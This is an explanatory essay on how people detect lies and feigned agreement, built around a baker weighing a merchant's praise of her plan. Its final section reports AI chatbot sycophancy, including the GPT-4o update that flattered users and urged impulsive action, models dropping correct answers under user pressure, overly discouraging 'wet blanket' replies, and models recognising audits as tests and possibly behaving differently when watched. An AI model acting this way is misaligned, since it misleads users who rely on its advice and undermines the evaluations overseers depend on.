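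Hartwig and Bond found that people mostly err by treating weak signs as strong, rather than by relying on the wrong signs. Across 57 signs, those that made speakers seem deceptive tended to be those that liars actually showed, with a correlation of 0.59. In studies that measured both perceived and actual deception in the same speakers, the correlation was 0.72. Hartwig and Bond found no evidence that people mistake a reliable mark of honesty for a mark of lying. The average sign had a correlation of 0.25 with judgments of deception but only 0.09 with deception itself.

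University of Edinburgh researchers had pairs play a game in which the speaker could lie at will, and coded more than 1,100 utterances for 19 possible signs of lying, such as pauses and eyebrow movements. Listeners reacted to the familiar signs within a few hundred milliseconds, but speakers produced those signs more often when telling the truth. Perhaps the liars suppressed the signs they expected listeners to look for. If so, a practised flatterer could look more relaxed than an honest friend.

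### The lens model

To work out why accuracy is low, Hartwig and Bond used a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He pictured a person judging something they cannot see directly, such as another person's honesty, through a set of visible cues, much as one sees an object through a lens. The judge can go wrong because the cues say little about the hidden fact, because the judge uses the cues inconsistently, or because the judge gives them the wrong relative weights. With some simplifying assumptions, these combine as:

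accuracy = predictability of lying from cues × predictability of judgments from cues × match between the two

Each term is a correlation. To get the first, a researcher finds the statistical formula that best predicts from the cues who is lying, and checks how well it does. The second comes from a formula that predicts whom the judges will call a liar. The match is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It would be 1 if judges weighted the cues in the same proportions as the best formula for detecting lies. The pooled studies gave:

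0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The cues people rely on already closely match the cues that indicate lying. If training corrected every mistaken belief about cues and raised this match to 1, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. (The 0.21 is a correlation that also covers studies using rating scales, so it isn't directly comparable with the 54% of correct verdicts.) Perfectly consistent judges would reach 0.33. If cues predicted lies as well as they predict the things people judge in other lens-model studies, where predictability averages 0.80, accuracy would reach 0.47 with no improvement in the judges. Hartwig and Bond conclude that the main obstacle is the weakness of the cues.

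Hartwig and Bond could not calculate the match within individual studies, so they inferred it from the other three numbers. This assumes that what the formula for lying misses is unrelated to what the formula for judgments misses. Using figures from other fields, they estimate that the match would be between 0.73 and 0.86 if judges picked up a little on something real that the researchers failed to measure. In that case, better beliefs could raise accuracy somewhat more, to about 0.27 at most, which is still much less than stronger cues would achieve.

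In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) told people to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was. People who followed this rule could tell lies from truths, while those who went by intuition did about as well as guessing. This is largely compatible with the lens model, in which judges lose a good deal of accuracy through inconsistency. A single rule makes them more consistent and keeps them from being distracted by a pleasant face. But the rule suits accounts of what somebody did or saw better than it suits agreement such as "Your plan is sound", which contains almost no detail whether or not the speaker means it.

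Hartwig and Bond advise making liars behave more differently from honest people. In one experiment they describe, everybody had touched a briefcase, and some had also stolen a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by mentioning the fingerprints, both groups gave plausible explanations. When the interviewer asked whether they had touched the briefcase without mentioning the fingerprints, the thieves often denied it, contradicting the evidence. The baker could try something similar by asking the merchant what rent a second shop could afford before telling him what hers will be. If he names a figure well below hers and then calls the plan sound, she will probably have learned more from that than she would from his expression.

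### How strong are the cues?

*Cues to Deception* combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying. On average, liars were less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less convincing. Their stories also had fewer of the small imperfections found in ordinary accounts, such as admitting they had forgotten something. But many of the behaviours had only a weak link with lying or no detectable link. The links were stronger when liars had a reason to succeed, particularly if the lie concerned what kind of person they were and not just money.

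These correlations translate into likelihood ratios if each sign follows a bell curve among both honest people and liars, and an observer suspects everyone above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. For pitch, with a correlation of 0.14, about 56% of liars and 44% of honest speakers would be above the midpoint, a ratio of 1.25. For lack of detail, the ratio would be about 1.4. For a sign of average strength, it would be about 1.16, almost the same as the 1.17 that the pooled studies give for a person's overall impression of honesty. Even these ratios overstate how much the signs would help the baker, who doesn't know where the midpoint is and can't tell whether a speaker's voice is always high.

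The true figures may be lower still. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show how a literature like this one can exaggerate effects. A small study can usually reach statistical significance only if it finds a large difference. If journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high, and a sign that has no connection with lying can look useful after two or three chance findings. Luke concludes that there is too little evidence to establish whether any particular sign is real. Hartwig and Bond's table fits this pattern, since its strongest correlation with lying, 0.45 for seeming indifferent, comes from only 100 speakers, while the correlation of zero for smiling comes from 1,313.

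If Luke is right, even the weak cues may be partly an illusion, which strengthens the case against the folk picture of lying. Several prominent philosophers have based their theories of when we may believe what others tell us on the assumption that liars show visible signs of insincerity. In *Deception detection research*, the philosopher Peter Graham argues that research has refuted this assumption, and that a hearer who believes somebody because no warning signs appeared therefore has much less support than these philosophers suppose.

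### Seeing, hearing and reading

In Bond and DePaulo's pooled studies, judges did worst with silent video, while those who read transcripts did not differ reliably from those who heard the speaker or both saw and heard them. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if leaks from the face and body were the main source of information. Transcripts could still be slightly better or worse, and fewer studies have used them than video, but anything the face adds to the words is too small to show up clearly in the averages.

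The table of cues suggests why. Apart from pitch, its stronger signs of lying concern what people say or how directly and confidently they say it. A silent video leaves the judge with smiles and eye movements, which hardly differ between liars and honest people.

The 1985 experiment on ingratiation seems to point the other way, since feigned agreement stood out most for judges who could see the speaker. But the experiment compared feigned agreement with feigned disagreement, and the gap between the two may have been larger for these judges partly because they were worse at spotting feigned disagreement. A larger gap doesn't show that they were more accurate overall. Eagerness to please may also show in the face more than other motives for lying do, and pooling lies told to please with lies about thefts and holidays may hide the difference. One experiment can't settle this. The baker might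 reasonably prefer to meet the merchant in person, but nobody has shown that she would judge him much better than if he wrote to her.

### High stakes and gut feelings

Some researchers think that these results underestimate people because most laboratory lies don't matter to the liar. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke has studied much more serious lies, told in public appeals for missing relatives by people who had sometimes killed them. In her earlier work, a combination of a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess" identified deceptive appeals with 90% accuracy. She suggests that highly motivated liars may give themselves away more because they try so hard to be believed. *Cues to Deception* gives this some support, as it found stronger signs among motivated liars.

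But ten Brinke's signs did not appear to work when she tried them on new cases, as she explains in UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*. This often happens when researchers fit a formula to a limited set of cases. The formula picks up coincidences in those cases along with any general patterns, so it is less accurate for other people. For much the same reason, Hartwig and Bond left out analyses in which researchers chose the cues after seeing which ones worked. The 90% is therefore not a good estimate of how accurately an observer could judge a stranger.

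Another suggestion is that people sense lies without realizing it, and that asking them for a verdict interferes. There is some evidence that people sense more than their verdicts show. They tend to feel more confident after a truthful statement than after a lie, whichever verdict they give. In *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2014), ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney showed people videos of suspects denying a theft. The viewers did no better than chance at saying who was lying, but a test of reaction times suggested that they associated the liars more readily with words about dishonesty.

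Franz and von Luxburg (2015) replied in *No Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* that a difference between average reactions doesn't show that people can tell individual liars from honest people. With enough viewers, a difference of a few milliseconds can be statistically significant even when any one viewer's reaction to any one suspect is nearly useless. When they checked how well the reactions would classify individual suspects, they found no good evidence of accuracy above chance. Hartwig and Bond also doubt that intuition could help much, because if liars and honest people behave almost alike, there is little difference for even the unconscious mind to detect.

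Neither argument would help the baker much, even if it were right. Polite agreement usually lacks the stakes that are supposed to make people leak signs of insincerity, and she would find it hard to act on a faint unease that she can't tell apart from worry about the lease.

### What reading behaviour adds

In the running example, agreement from a source of unknown kind raised the baker's confidence to 72.5%. She signs the lease only if she reaches 80%. The table shows how confident she would be if she also judged whether the agreement was sincere, at various levels of skill. As before, indiscriminate sources are assumed to feign their agreement and discriminating ones to mean it. Her impression of sincerity is also assumed to depend only on the kind of source, not on whether the plan is good.

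| How often she judges sincerity correctly | Confidence if source seems sincere | Confidence if source seems insincere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average for the pooled studies | 73.5% | 71.4% |
| 73%, the best sample in those studies | 78.5% | 67.6% |
| 90%, as in ten Brinke's original cases | 83.7% | 64.4% |
| Always | 87.1% | 62.6% |

She would have to judge sincerity correctly about 78% of the time to reach 80%, and none of the pooled samples did that well. At any realistic level of skill, watching the speaker would not change her decision.

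The assumption about sincerity is generous. If half of the indiscriminate sources meant what they said, as her friend with the out-of-date rent does, an impression of sincerity formed with average accuracy would raise her estimate only to 73.0%.

The other assumption could be too strict. Leakage in Ekman and Friesen's sense would reveal what the merchant privately thinks, and his private opinion might be reliable even if his praise is worthless. Suppose he praises every plan but privately approves of 90% of good ones and 20% of bad ones. If the baker could read him perfectly, he would be as useful to her as the discriminating source. Her initial 60% would rise to 87% when he meant his praise and fall to 16% when he didn't. If she read his face and voice with average accuracy, it would rise only to 63% when she judged him sincere and fall only to 56% when she didn't.

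Reading his behaviour could also leave her worse off than ignoring it. In Ziano and Wang's interrogation videos, a five-second pause raised the odds of a guilty verdict about fourfold, but pauses had almost no relation to lying in the pooled studies. If she treated a pause as four times as likely from an indiscriminate source as from a discriminating one, her confidence in the plan would fall from 72.5% to 66% with little justification.

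## What do people rely on when there is no behaviour to read?

Before the merchant comments on the plan, the baker knows that he sells flour and that a second shop would need more of it. This is context information, which means what she knows about the situation, the motive or the speaker in general, as opposed to signs in the statement itself. Researchers agree that people use it but disagree about whether they use it all the time or only after something has made them suspicious.

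### Two accounts of belief

In Levine's truth-default theory, people normally don't consider the possibility of a lie until something triggers doubt. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a nervous manner, a remark from a third person or a clash with what the listener already knows, and it may come weeks after the conversation. Levine thinks this default usually serves people well, because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. But it also means that a liar can sometimes fool them.

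*ALIED* (Street, 2015) proposes a rival account, the adaptive lie detector, in which people look first for information about the particular statement. If Mark says he has never been to France, a photograph of him beside the Eiffel Tower shows that he has. Without such clear evidence, people make an informed guess from what they know about such speakers in general, for example that salespeople often lie to them. Usually this makes them lean towards belief (the truth bias), since most people are usually honest. But the account predicts that they will lean towards disbelief where they expect lies.

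Street points to police officers, who expect people to lie to them and tend to disbelieve what they hear. Levine, however, has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own data, even in a 1990 experiment that made people highly suspicious.

If Levine is right, knowing that the merchant wants to sell flour protects the baker only if she thinks of it, so a timely reminder could help. If Street is right, she already allows for what she believes about merchants, so a reminder will add little unless that belief is wrong.

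Street complains that truth-default theory has an open-ended list of triggers, so its supporters can call anything that leads to disbelief a trigger after the fact. He suggests a test in which speakers lie more and more often in a place where listeners expect lies. On his account, listeners should become more accurate, because their guesses of "lie" will more often be right. If people have a fixed tendency to believe, listeners should become less accurate.

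### An experiment with invented signs

In *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* (Street, Bischof and colleagues, 2015), the researchers told 80 people about a trivia game whose players had a chance to cheat. Every player later denied cheating, so any who had cheated were lying. The researchers had made up the game, so they could decide how informative each sign of lying would be.

Participants first learned about four signs: a higher voice, an expressive face, silences in mid-sentence, and words such as "I" and "me". On each trial, the screen showed one sign that a player had displayed. The participant guessed whether the player's denial was true, and the computer then gave the right answer. After 40 trials with each sign, a participant might have learned that players with a higher voice told the truth 80% of the time and players who fell silent only 30%. These percentages ranged from 20% to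 80% and differed between participants. A sign at 50% was useless because players told the truth half the time overall.

The researchers provided the context only at this point. They told one group that the game was hard, so most players who claimed a good score must have cheated and lied about it. They told the other group that the game was easy, so most denials of cheating were true. Both groups then judged 80 more players without feedback.

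When the sign was useless, the group that expected lies answered "truth" 41% of the time, compared with 67% in the group that expected honesty. The more informative the sign was, in either direction, the less difference the context made.

Bayes' rule produces the same pattern. Suppose one listener expects 60% of players to be honest and another expects 40%. A useless sign leaves them 20 points apart. If both instead see a sign that is four times as common among honest players as among liars, they move to 86% and 73%, only 13 points apart. The participants may have combined sign and context in roughly this way, or they may have used whichever seemed more informative and ignored the other. Street and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of each strategy and found little difference between them, though they cautiously prefer the first.

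Peebles and Street (2024), in *Combining individuating and context-general cues in lie detection*, closely reproduced the verdicts with a computer simulation of memory. In the simulation, expecting lies makes it easier to recall that a sign went with lying. They adjusted three settings to fit the data, so the simulation shows only that ordinary memory could produce the effect.

### What the experiment leaves open

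The 41% figure counts against the idea that people tend to believe others regardless of what they know about the situation. But truth-default theory allows for suspicion, and its supporters can reply that the researchers triggered suspicion by saying that most players had lied. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary that defends the theory, goes further, arguing that merely asking people about honesty makes them think of deception, and that without such prompting they catch almost no lies as they hear them. Experiments in which participants must choose "lie" or "truth" on every trial cannot show what people do without that prompt.

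The experiment also had no group that was told nothing about the game's difficulty. Street and colleagues expect that such a group would have behaved like the people who thought the game was easy. That result would not have distinguished the theories, since both predict that uninformed people will mostly believe what they hear.

Street has some other evidence that guesswork contributes to the truth bias. The bias shrinks or disappears when people may answer "unsure", as it should if part of it comes from people who don't know but have to answer. This evidence also comes from people who are already judging honesty. Levine's account may describe the baker as she chats with the merchant, and Street's may describe her that evening, when she starts to wonder whether he meant it.

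### How lies come to light

In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they had found out. Most had relied on other people, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they already knew, and many had found out long afterwards. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, report that in an analysis of four such studies, 82% of the indicators of lying were non-behavioural and 17% were behavioural. One further study did not find this difference.

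Participants in such studies answer from memory and are asked only what finally revealed the lie. Novotny, Carr and colleagues replicated the original study in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, but argue that discovery is a process. A nervous look may raise a suspicion that leads someone to look for hard evidence, and that person may later mention only the evidence.

Sánchez and colleagues had 25 students fill in a survey each time they caught somebody lying to them over ten weeks. The students reported 67 lies, 61% of which they had discovered without suspecting anything first. For these lies, 83% of the indicators were non-behavioural. When the students did suspect a lie, about a third of their strategies involved looking for behavioural signs. But of the 19 strategies they called most useful, only four involved looking for behavioural signs, while 14 involved looking for other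 kinds of information. The sample was small, and nobody checked that the reported lies were really lies.

Feigned agreement is harder to expose in this way. A photograph of a student at a party can prove that she lied to her boyfriend about studying on Saturday night, but no photograph can show that the merchant secretly dislikes the plan. The baker would have to hear it from someone the merchant had confided in, or see the merchant act as if the plan will fail, perhaps by refusing to supply the second shop on credit.

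### Context and accuracy

Context can also help people judge a statement when they hear it. In eight experiments by Blair and colleagues (2010), observers were right 57% of the time when they had only the speaker's behaviour, and 75% of the time when they also had relevant background information. In a case about a theft, they might compare the speaker's story with where the theft happened and what the thief took. Street adds that the information helped only when the researchers encouraged people to attend to it.

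On the same assumptions as before, if the baker could judge the merchant's sincerity correctly 75% of the time, finding him sincere would raise her confidence in the plan from 72.5% to 79%, just short of the 80% she needs to sign the lease. Background facts may also help less with opinions than with accounts of a theft.

In a 2013 experiment by Bond and colleagues, observers who could only watch the speakers were right about who was lying 51% of the time. Those who also knew the speakers' incentives were right 76% of the time, and those who knew the incentives but could not see the speakers were right 97% of the time. Watching the speakers evidently distracted people from better information. But the incentives in this experiment indicated perfectly who was lying, so the 97% shows that people can use a perfect clue. Motives outside the laboratory are seldom that clear. The merchant, for example,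 wants to sell flour whether or not he likes the plan, so his motive doesn't show whether his agreement is sincere.

*Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) describes an airport field experiment that more directly compared judging by behaviour with judging by content. Security agents trained for two weeks either to spot suspicious signs or to question passengers actively about what they said. The first method caught 3% of the researchers' mock passengers, and the second caught about two thirds.

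In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022), Levine advises interviewers to investigate before they interview. He points out that how plausible a statement seems depends on what the listener knows. If the baker has looked up local rents before she talks to the merchant, she will notice if he calls an absurd rent reasonable.

### What the speaker stands to gain

When people use context to judge agreement, they most often consider the speaker's motive. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) define flattery as praise, accurate or not, that is meant to win someone's liking for personal gain. Agreeing with someone's opinions can serve the same purpose, and researchers call this opinion conformity.

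Employees who don't control money or promotions may try to please those who do, and Rogers and colleagues note that people in high positions are among the most frequent targets. The research they review links flattery to better performance ratings, job offers and seats on company boards. The baker should therefore give less weight to her assistant's approval than to the same words from someone equally knowledgeable who doesn't depend on her for wages. The assistant may well be sincere, but he has more reason to approve of a bad plan.

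A motive can also change within a few minutes. HKUST (2016) describes research by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta on how customers react when they overhear a salesperson praising another customer's fashion sense. The praise looks like an attempt to make a sale if the other customer has not yet bought anything, but seems more sincere if it comes after the purchase. The merchant's praise would likewise be more credible if the baker had already signed a contract with another supplier.

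Agreement is especially informative when it goes against the speaker's interest. Suppose a café owner who would lose customers to the new shop approves of half of the good plans he hears about and only 5% of the bad ones. His approval would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and would raise the baker's confidence from 60% to 94%. (She would have to rule out that he hopes the expansion will ruin her.)

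### Why the flattered believe

Onlookers are more likely than the person being praised to attribute cynical motives to a flatterer, according to work by the psychologist Roos Vonk (2002) cited by Rogers and colleagues. Praise is pleasant and usually matches what the recipient already thinks of herself, so she has little reason to examine it. She may also feel that she owes the flatterer something in return.

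Onlookers may also judge the person being flattered. Across 13 studies with 4,612 people, Rogers and colleagues found that observers who saw a leader do a favour for a flatterer often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery, and thought the leader less competent. The observers could be wrong, since a leader may see through the flattery and have other reasons for doing the favour.

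Some of the gap between recipients and onlookers might exist even without vanity. People who think a plan is good expect honest advisers to praise it, so praise gives them less reason to suspect flattery. Suppose a baker is 90% sure her plan is good and an onlooker is only 30% sure. Both think that half of all advisers are discriminating, meaning they approve only good plans, and that the rest approve every plan. When an adviser approves, the baker should put the chance that he is discriminating at 47%, and the onlooker should put it at 23%.

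Onlookers are biased too. Chan and Sengupta explain in *Observing flattery* that people who hear someone else receive a compliment spontaneously compare themselves with that person. Some of their seemingly shrewd suspicion of the flatterer may therefore be envy. The baker could still learn something by asking a friend who doesn't run a bakery what he thought of the merchant's praise.

Flattery can work even when people see through it. In a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta, described in the magazine Medical Economics, 55 students read a flattering advertisement from a shop that clearly wanted their business. They rated the shop more highly after reading it, both when they had little time to think and when the researchers asked them again days later. The effect was stronger among students who had criticized themselves and weaker among those who had affirmed their own worth.

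The students rated the shop, so the experiment doesn't show that they believed the compliments. Similarly, the baker might dismiss the merchant's opinion of her plan but still buy flour from him because he was nice about it.

### How often do such people flatter?

When the statement gives no useful signs, the baker's judgment can be only as good as her estimate of how often people like the merchant agree regardless of the facts. The table uses the two kinds of source from the running example and varies the share who agree regardless. Before she hears that the plan is sound, she is 60% sure that it is.

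| Share of such people who agree indiscriminately | Confidence after agreement |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 64% |

Her confidence differs by about 20 points between the top and bottom rows, while an impression of sincerity formed with average skill changes it by about two points. She should sign the lease only if she thinks that fewer than about 22% of such people are indiscriminate. If she believes that 10% are indiscriminate but the true figure is 90%, she will sign with 84% confidence when she should have 64%. If she makes the opposite mistake, she could miss out on a good shop. Street similarly argues that guessing from context is a sensible way to judge lies in general, but that it can be wildly inaccurate if people are wrong about the context.

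One source of error is that people generalize from themselves. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot, 2024), people played an online card game without seeing or hearing the other player. Both players saw the same seven red and blue cards. The computer picked one at random for each player, who then reported its colour. Blue beat red, so anyone with a red card could gain by lying. A claim to have blue was suspicious if six of the seven cards were red.

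In the first experiment, 102 participants suspected 44% of the lies and 20% of the honest reports. They were therefore 2.2 times as likely to suspect a lie as an honest report, compared with 1.2 times in Bond and DePaulo's pooled studies. The tasks are very different, but people evidently don't need a face or a voice to detect lies if the situation gives them enough information.

Participants were also more suspicious of the other player in rounds where they had lied themselves, although their own lies told them nothing about the other player. A statistical model that ignored those lies and used only how surprising and convenient each report was did better than the participants. Zheng and colleagues conclude that relying on their own behaviour made people less accurate. This probably explains only part of the gap, because people gave their own behaviour much less weight than a surprising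 claim in the other player's favour. The model also had an advantage because the researchers set its weights using the true answers, which the participants never learned. Still, people who lied more were more suspicious overall, so a baker who would never flatter a customer may underestimate how often merchants do it.

Knowledge of a particular setting can correct such estimates. The editorial *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* summarizes a survey of fraud victims and people who narrowly escaped fraud. Knowing about fraud had helped in about half of the escapes. General distrust is a poor substitute. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that people judged both lies and truths less accurately when the researchers had made them distrustful.

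Experience alone may not give the baker a good estimate, because she can count only the flattery she finds out about. If a hundred merchants have praised her plans insincerely and she has caught three of them, she will think merchants far more honest than they are.

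## What is left to read when a chatbot agrees in text?

When the flour merchant likes the baker's plan, she can work out that he wants to sell more flour. Looking for a motive helps her less with a chatbot. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, a comparison of human and AI sycophancy, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI system has no self-interest in the usual sense. It earns no commission on flour and has no boss to please. Training can still make it tend to agree, so she could be misled if she takes its approval as disinterested.

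### How approval turns into agreement

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. After a model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of ideal replies, it goes through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to prompts, reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The company decides how much each signal counts.

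The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

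Ratings would do that because the baker can rate a reply within a minute of reading it, but she won't know for a year whether the shop covers its costs. When she rates it, praise for a bad plan feels just like praise for a good one. Training on many such ratings rewards both kinds of praise, so it raises the model's rate of agreement with people who are wrong as well as with people who are right. As both rates approach 100%, the likelihood ratio approaches 1. Ratings carry some information about truth, since users who already know the answer can mark down a mistake. They carry the least when users can't check the answer, which is also when people most want advice.

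The checks before release had a similar weakness, because they too relied partly on users' approval, which had helped to train the model. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the results of its other behaviour tests generally looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction.

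OpenAI wrote this explanation itself, a week after the event, and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The explanation is still valuable because few outsiders could have known which signals changed.

### What developers report now

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany major new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), from June, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has a chapter on alignment with headings for obeying restrictions and for deceptive interactions with users, but none for sycophancy. (A company can of course run a test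 without giving it a heading.)

A marked improvement is good news, but the baker can't put it into Bayes' rule. Many tests of sycophancy measure only how often a model agrees with people who are wrong. The table compares two ways a developer could improve the indiscriminate source from the running example, for a user who starts out 60% sure.

| Version of the model | Agrees if user is right | Agrees if user is wrong | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
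| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95% | 85% | 63% | 33% |
| Harsher with everybody | 67% | 60% | 63% | 55% |
| Better at spotting bad plans | 90% | 60% | 69% | 27% |

Both new versions agree with 60% of the users who are wrong, so a test that included only those users would score them equally. But the harsher model's agreement is no better a sign that a plan is good than it was before. Its objections, which used to be rare and informative, are now much less reliable. A rise in wet-blanket replies is therefore a reason to ask whether the developer has made the model harsher or better at telling good plans from bad. Sonnet 5's wet-blanket replies rose slightly while its sycophancy fell markedly, which would also fit mostly the second change.

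Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Anthropic looks for this in its newest models by examining their internal activity during automated audits. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. These audits cover many kinds of behaviour, so the 43% is not specific to sycophancy. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. If a model flatters people less when it detects a test, the baker will meet more flattery than the published results suggest. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic describes the effects on behaviour so far as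 modest.

### Does a model have anything to leak?

Researchers have traced human leakage to emotion, to the effort of holding back the truth and to people's imperfect control of their bodies.

Emotion shows through the body, which a text chatbot lacks. Du and colleagues note that its only substitutes for nonverbal signals are verbal ones, such as exclamation marks and emoticons. Training can shape these as easily as any other part of the message. Anthropic assesses its models' "affect" in its work on model welfare, so something like a mood could conceivably influence a reply. But this would help the baker only if the mood differed between sound and unsound plans.

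Signs of mental effort don't reliably show whether a chatbot's agreement is sincere. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a standard model does about the same amount of calculation for each token whether the sentence is true or false, so it doesn't slow down before an awkward word. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they spend longer on some questions than on others. The extra reasoning could reflect a conflict between the evidence and the user's wishes, but it could just as well reflect a complicated question.

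Ekman and Friesen thought that people guard their faces more closely than their feet. Similarly, training may shape some parts of a chatbot's reply more than others. Users probably react most strongly to the verdict at the top and pay less attention to the figures further down. A chatbot might then call the plan sound but list costs that exceed the shop's expected income. This is only an analogy, and a simple error would produce the same contradiction. Still, the baker can check the costs with a calculator, while she has no similar way to check what the merchant's foot movements mean.

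Training also tends to remove any sign of doubt that readers dislike. If half-hearted praise gets fewer thumbs-up than warm praise, the model will produce less of it, and it learns from far more conversations than any flatterer has in a lifetime. The signs most likely to remain are those readers don't notice, and these can't help the baker unless someone discovers them and tells her.

She also loses the help of other people. Du and colleagues observe that human flattery often has an audience, which might be more suspicious than she is, while conversations with chatbots usually take place in private.

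### Can a model be insincere?

In its first statement about the April update, OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on the company's forum). People usually call someone disingenuous if he knows better than he lets on, and it is debatable whether a model can know better.

Du and colleagues think a chatbot can't be insincere, at least not in the way a person can. A human sycophant agrees on purpose, to win a promotion or a sale. Du and colleagues argue that AI systems lack intentions and conscious goals, and agree too much because of their training data, their objectives and their designers' choices. On this view, a chatbot that praises a bad plan is inaccurate rather than insincere.

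The argument that a chatbot can be insincere rests on its behaviour. A model may answer a neutral question correctly, then abandon that answer when the user asserts a wrong one, as some models did in Huang and Zhang's arithmetic experiment. If "thinking" that an answer is right only means having it available and giving it when nobody is pushing, then a model can say something other than what it thinks. This is insincerity in a limited sense, without guilt or scheming, but it may be the kind that matters to somebody who is about to sign a lease.

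One weakness of this argument is that it assumes the neutral answer is the model's real opinion. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer even when no user is pushing for one, and then it is unclear which answer is the real opinion. The user's assertion may also change whatever the model has in place of an opinion, so that the model adopts the user's view before agreeing with it. It would then be like an impressionable friend who sincerely agrees with whoever spoke last.

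If a chatbot approves of everything, its approval is equally weak evidence whether the chatbot resembles a hypocrite, an impressionable friend or a bathroom scale. The comparison matters more for the search for cues. If the chatbot is like a hypocrite, it has a hidden opinion that researchers might hope to find in the model's internal activity. Even a perfect lie detector would find nothing if the chatbot is like the impressionable friend, because that friend isn't hiding an opinion.

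### What the baker can still see

She has the words of the reply, the order in which the two of them spoke, and the time the answer took.

Praise is the most obvious of these signs. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that separates two often confused kinds of sycophancy: "numerical", where the model moves its answer towards what the user believes, and "verbal", which is the flattery and reassurance around the answer. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot might call the baker's question brilliant and then tell her that the rent is unaffordable, or it might adjust its cost estimate towards hers without praising her at all. The MIT researchers plan to measure both kinds in leading models, and to vary them separately to see how each affects people's decisions. They have not yet reported results, and it is still unclear how closely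 praise is linked to indiscriminate agreement.

The link would have to be strong to be of much use. Suppose lavish praise accompanied 60% of the indiscriminate source's agreements and 40% of the discriminating source's. A lavish reply would then leave the baker 70% sure of her plan and a plain one 75% sure, compared with 72.5% if she ignored the style. She would sign the lease at 80%, but to get there she would need a cue about 3.6 times as common in the discriminating source's agreements as in the indiscriminate source's. Style is also easy to change. LaMontagne mentions that some developers now offer a menu of personalities, and a chatbot set to a blunter one could drop the compliments while approving the same plans.

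Hedging is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A careful adviser hedges where the evidence is thin, but a chatbot may hedge regardless of the evidence. The baker learns nothing from advice to consult an accountant if the chatbot adds it to every plan. A chatbot can also be gloomy about every plan, as the wet-blanket replies show. A specific condition is more promising because she can check it. If the chatbot says the plan works only below a certain rent, she can compare that figure with the lease.

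Length and fluency probably help less. Among people, a detailed account is somewhat more likely to be honest, partly because detail is hard to invent, but a language model can produce a page of plausible detail about a bad plan as easily as about a good one. Fluency cannot separate good sources from bad ones because chatbots' replies are nearly always clear. In an experiment with GPT-4o described below, people rated the clarity of its replies an average of 6.3 out of 7 on one kind of task and 6.5 on another.

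Researchers know more about shifts of position. Du and colleagues use the terms "stance drift" and "position collapse" for a model that states a view, then switches to the user's when the user objects without offering a new argument. In tests by Kim and Flanigan and by Huang and Zhang, how much a change of position was worth as evidence depended on the model and the subject. These results don't support treating every collapse as proof that the source is worthless.

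What the user said just before the shift also matters. If the baker adds that the landlord will pay for the ovens, a good adviser should view the plan more favorably. If she only repeats that she is sure, the adviser has learned very little.

But she can see a shift only if the chatbot gave an opinion before she gave hers, and she opened the conversation by saying she expected the shop to cover its costs. The chatbot may have adapted its first reply to that remark, and she has no earlier opinion to compare that reply with.

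### A wait before the answer

People read meaning into a chatbot's delay. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) with 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person completed three tasks with GPT-4o. Half had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest had advisory ones, such as weighing a promotion against a new job or improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist.

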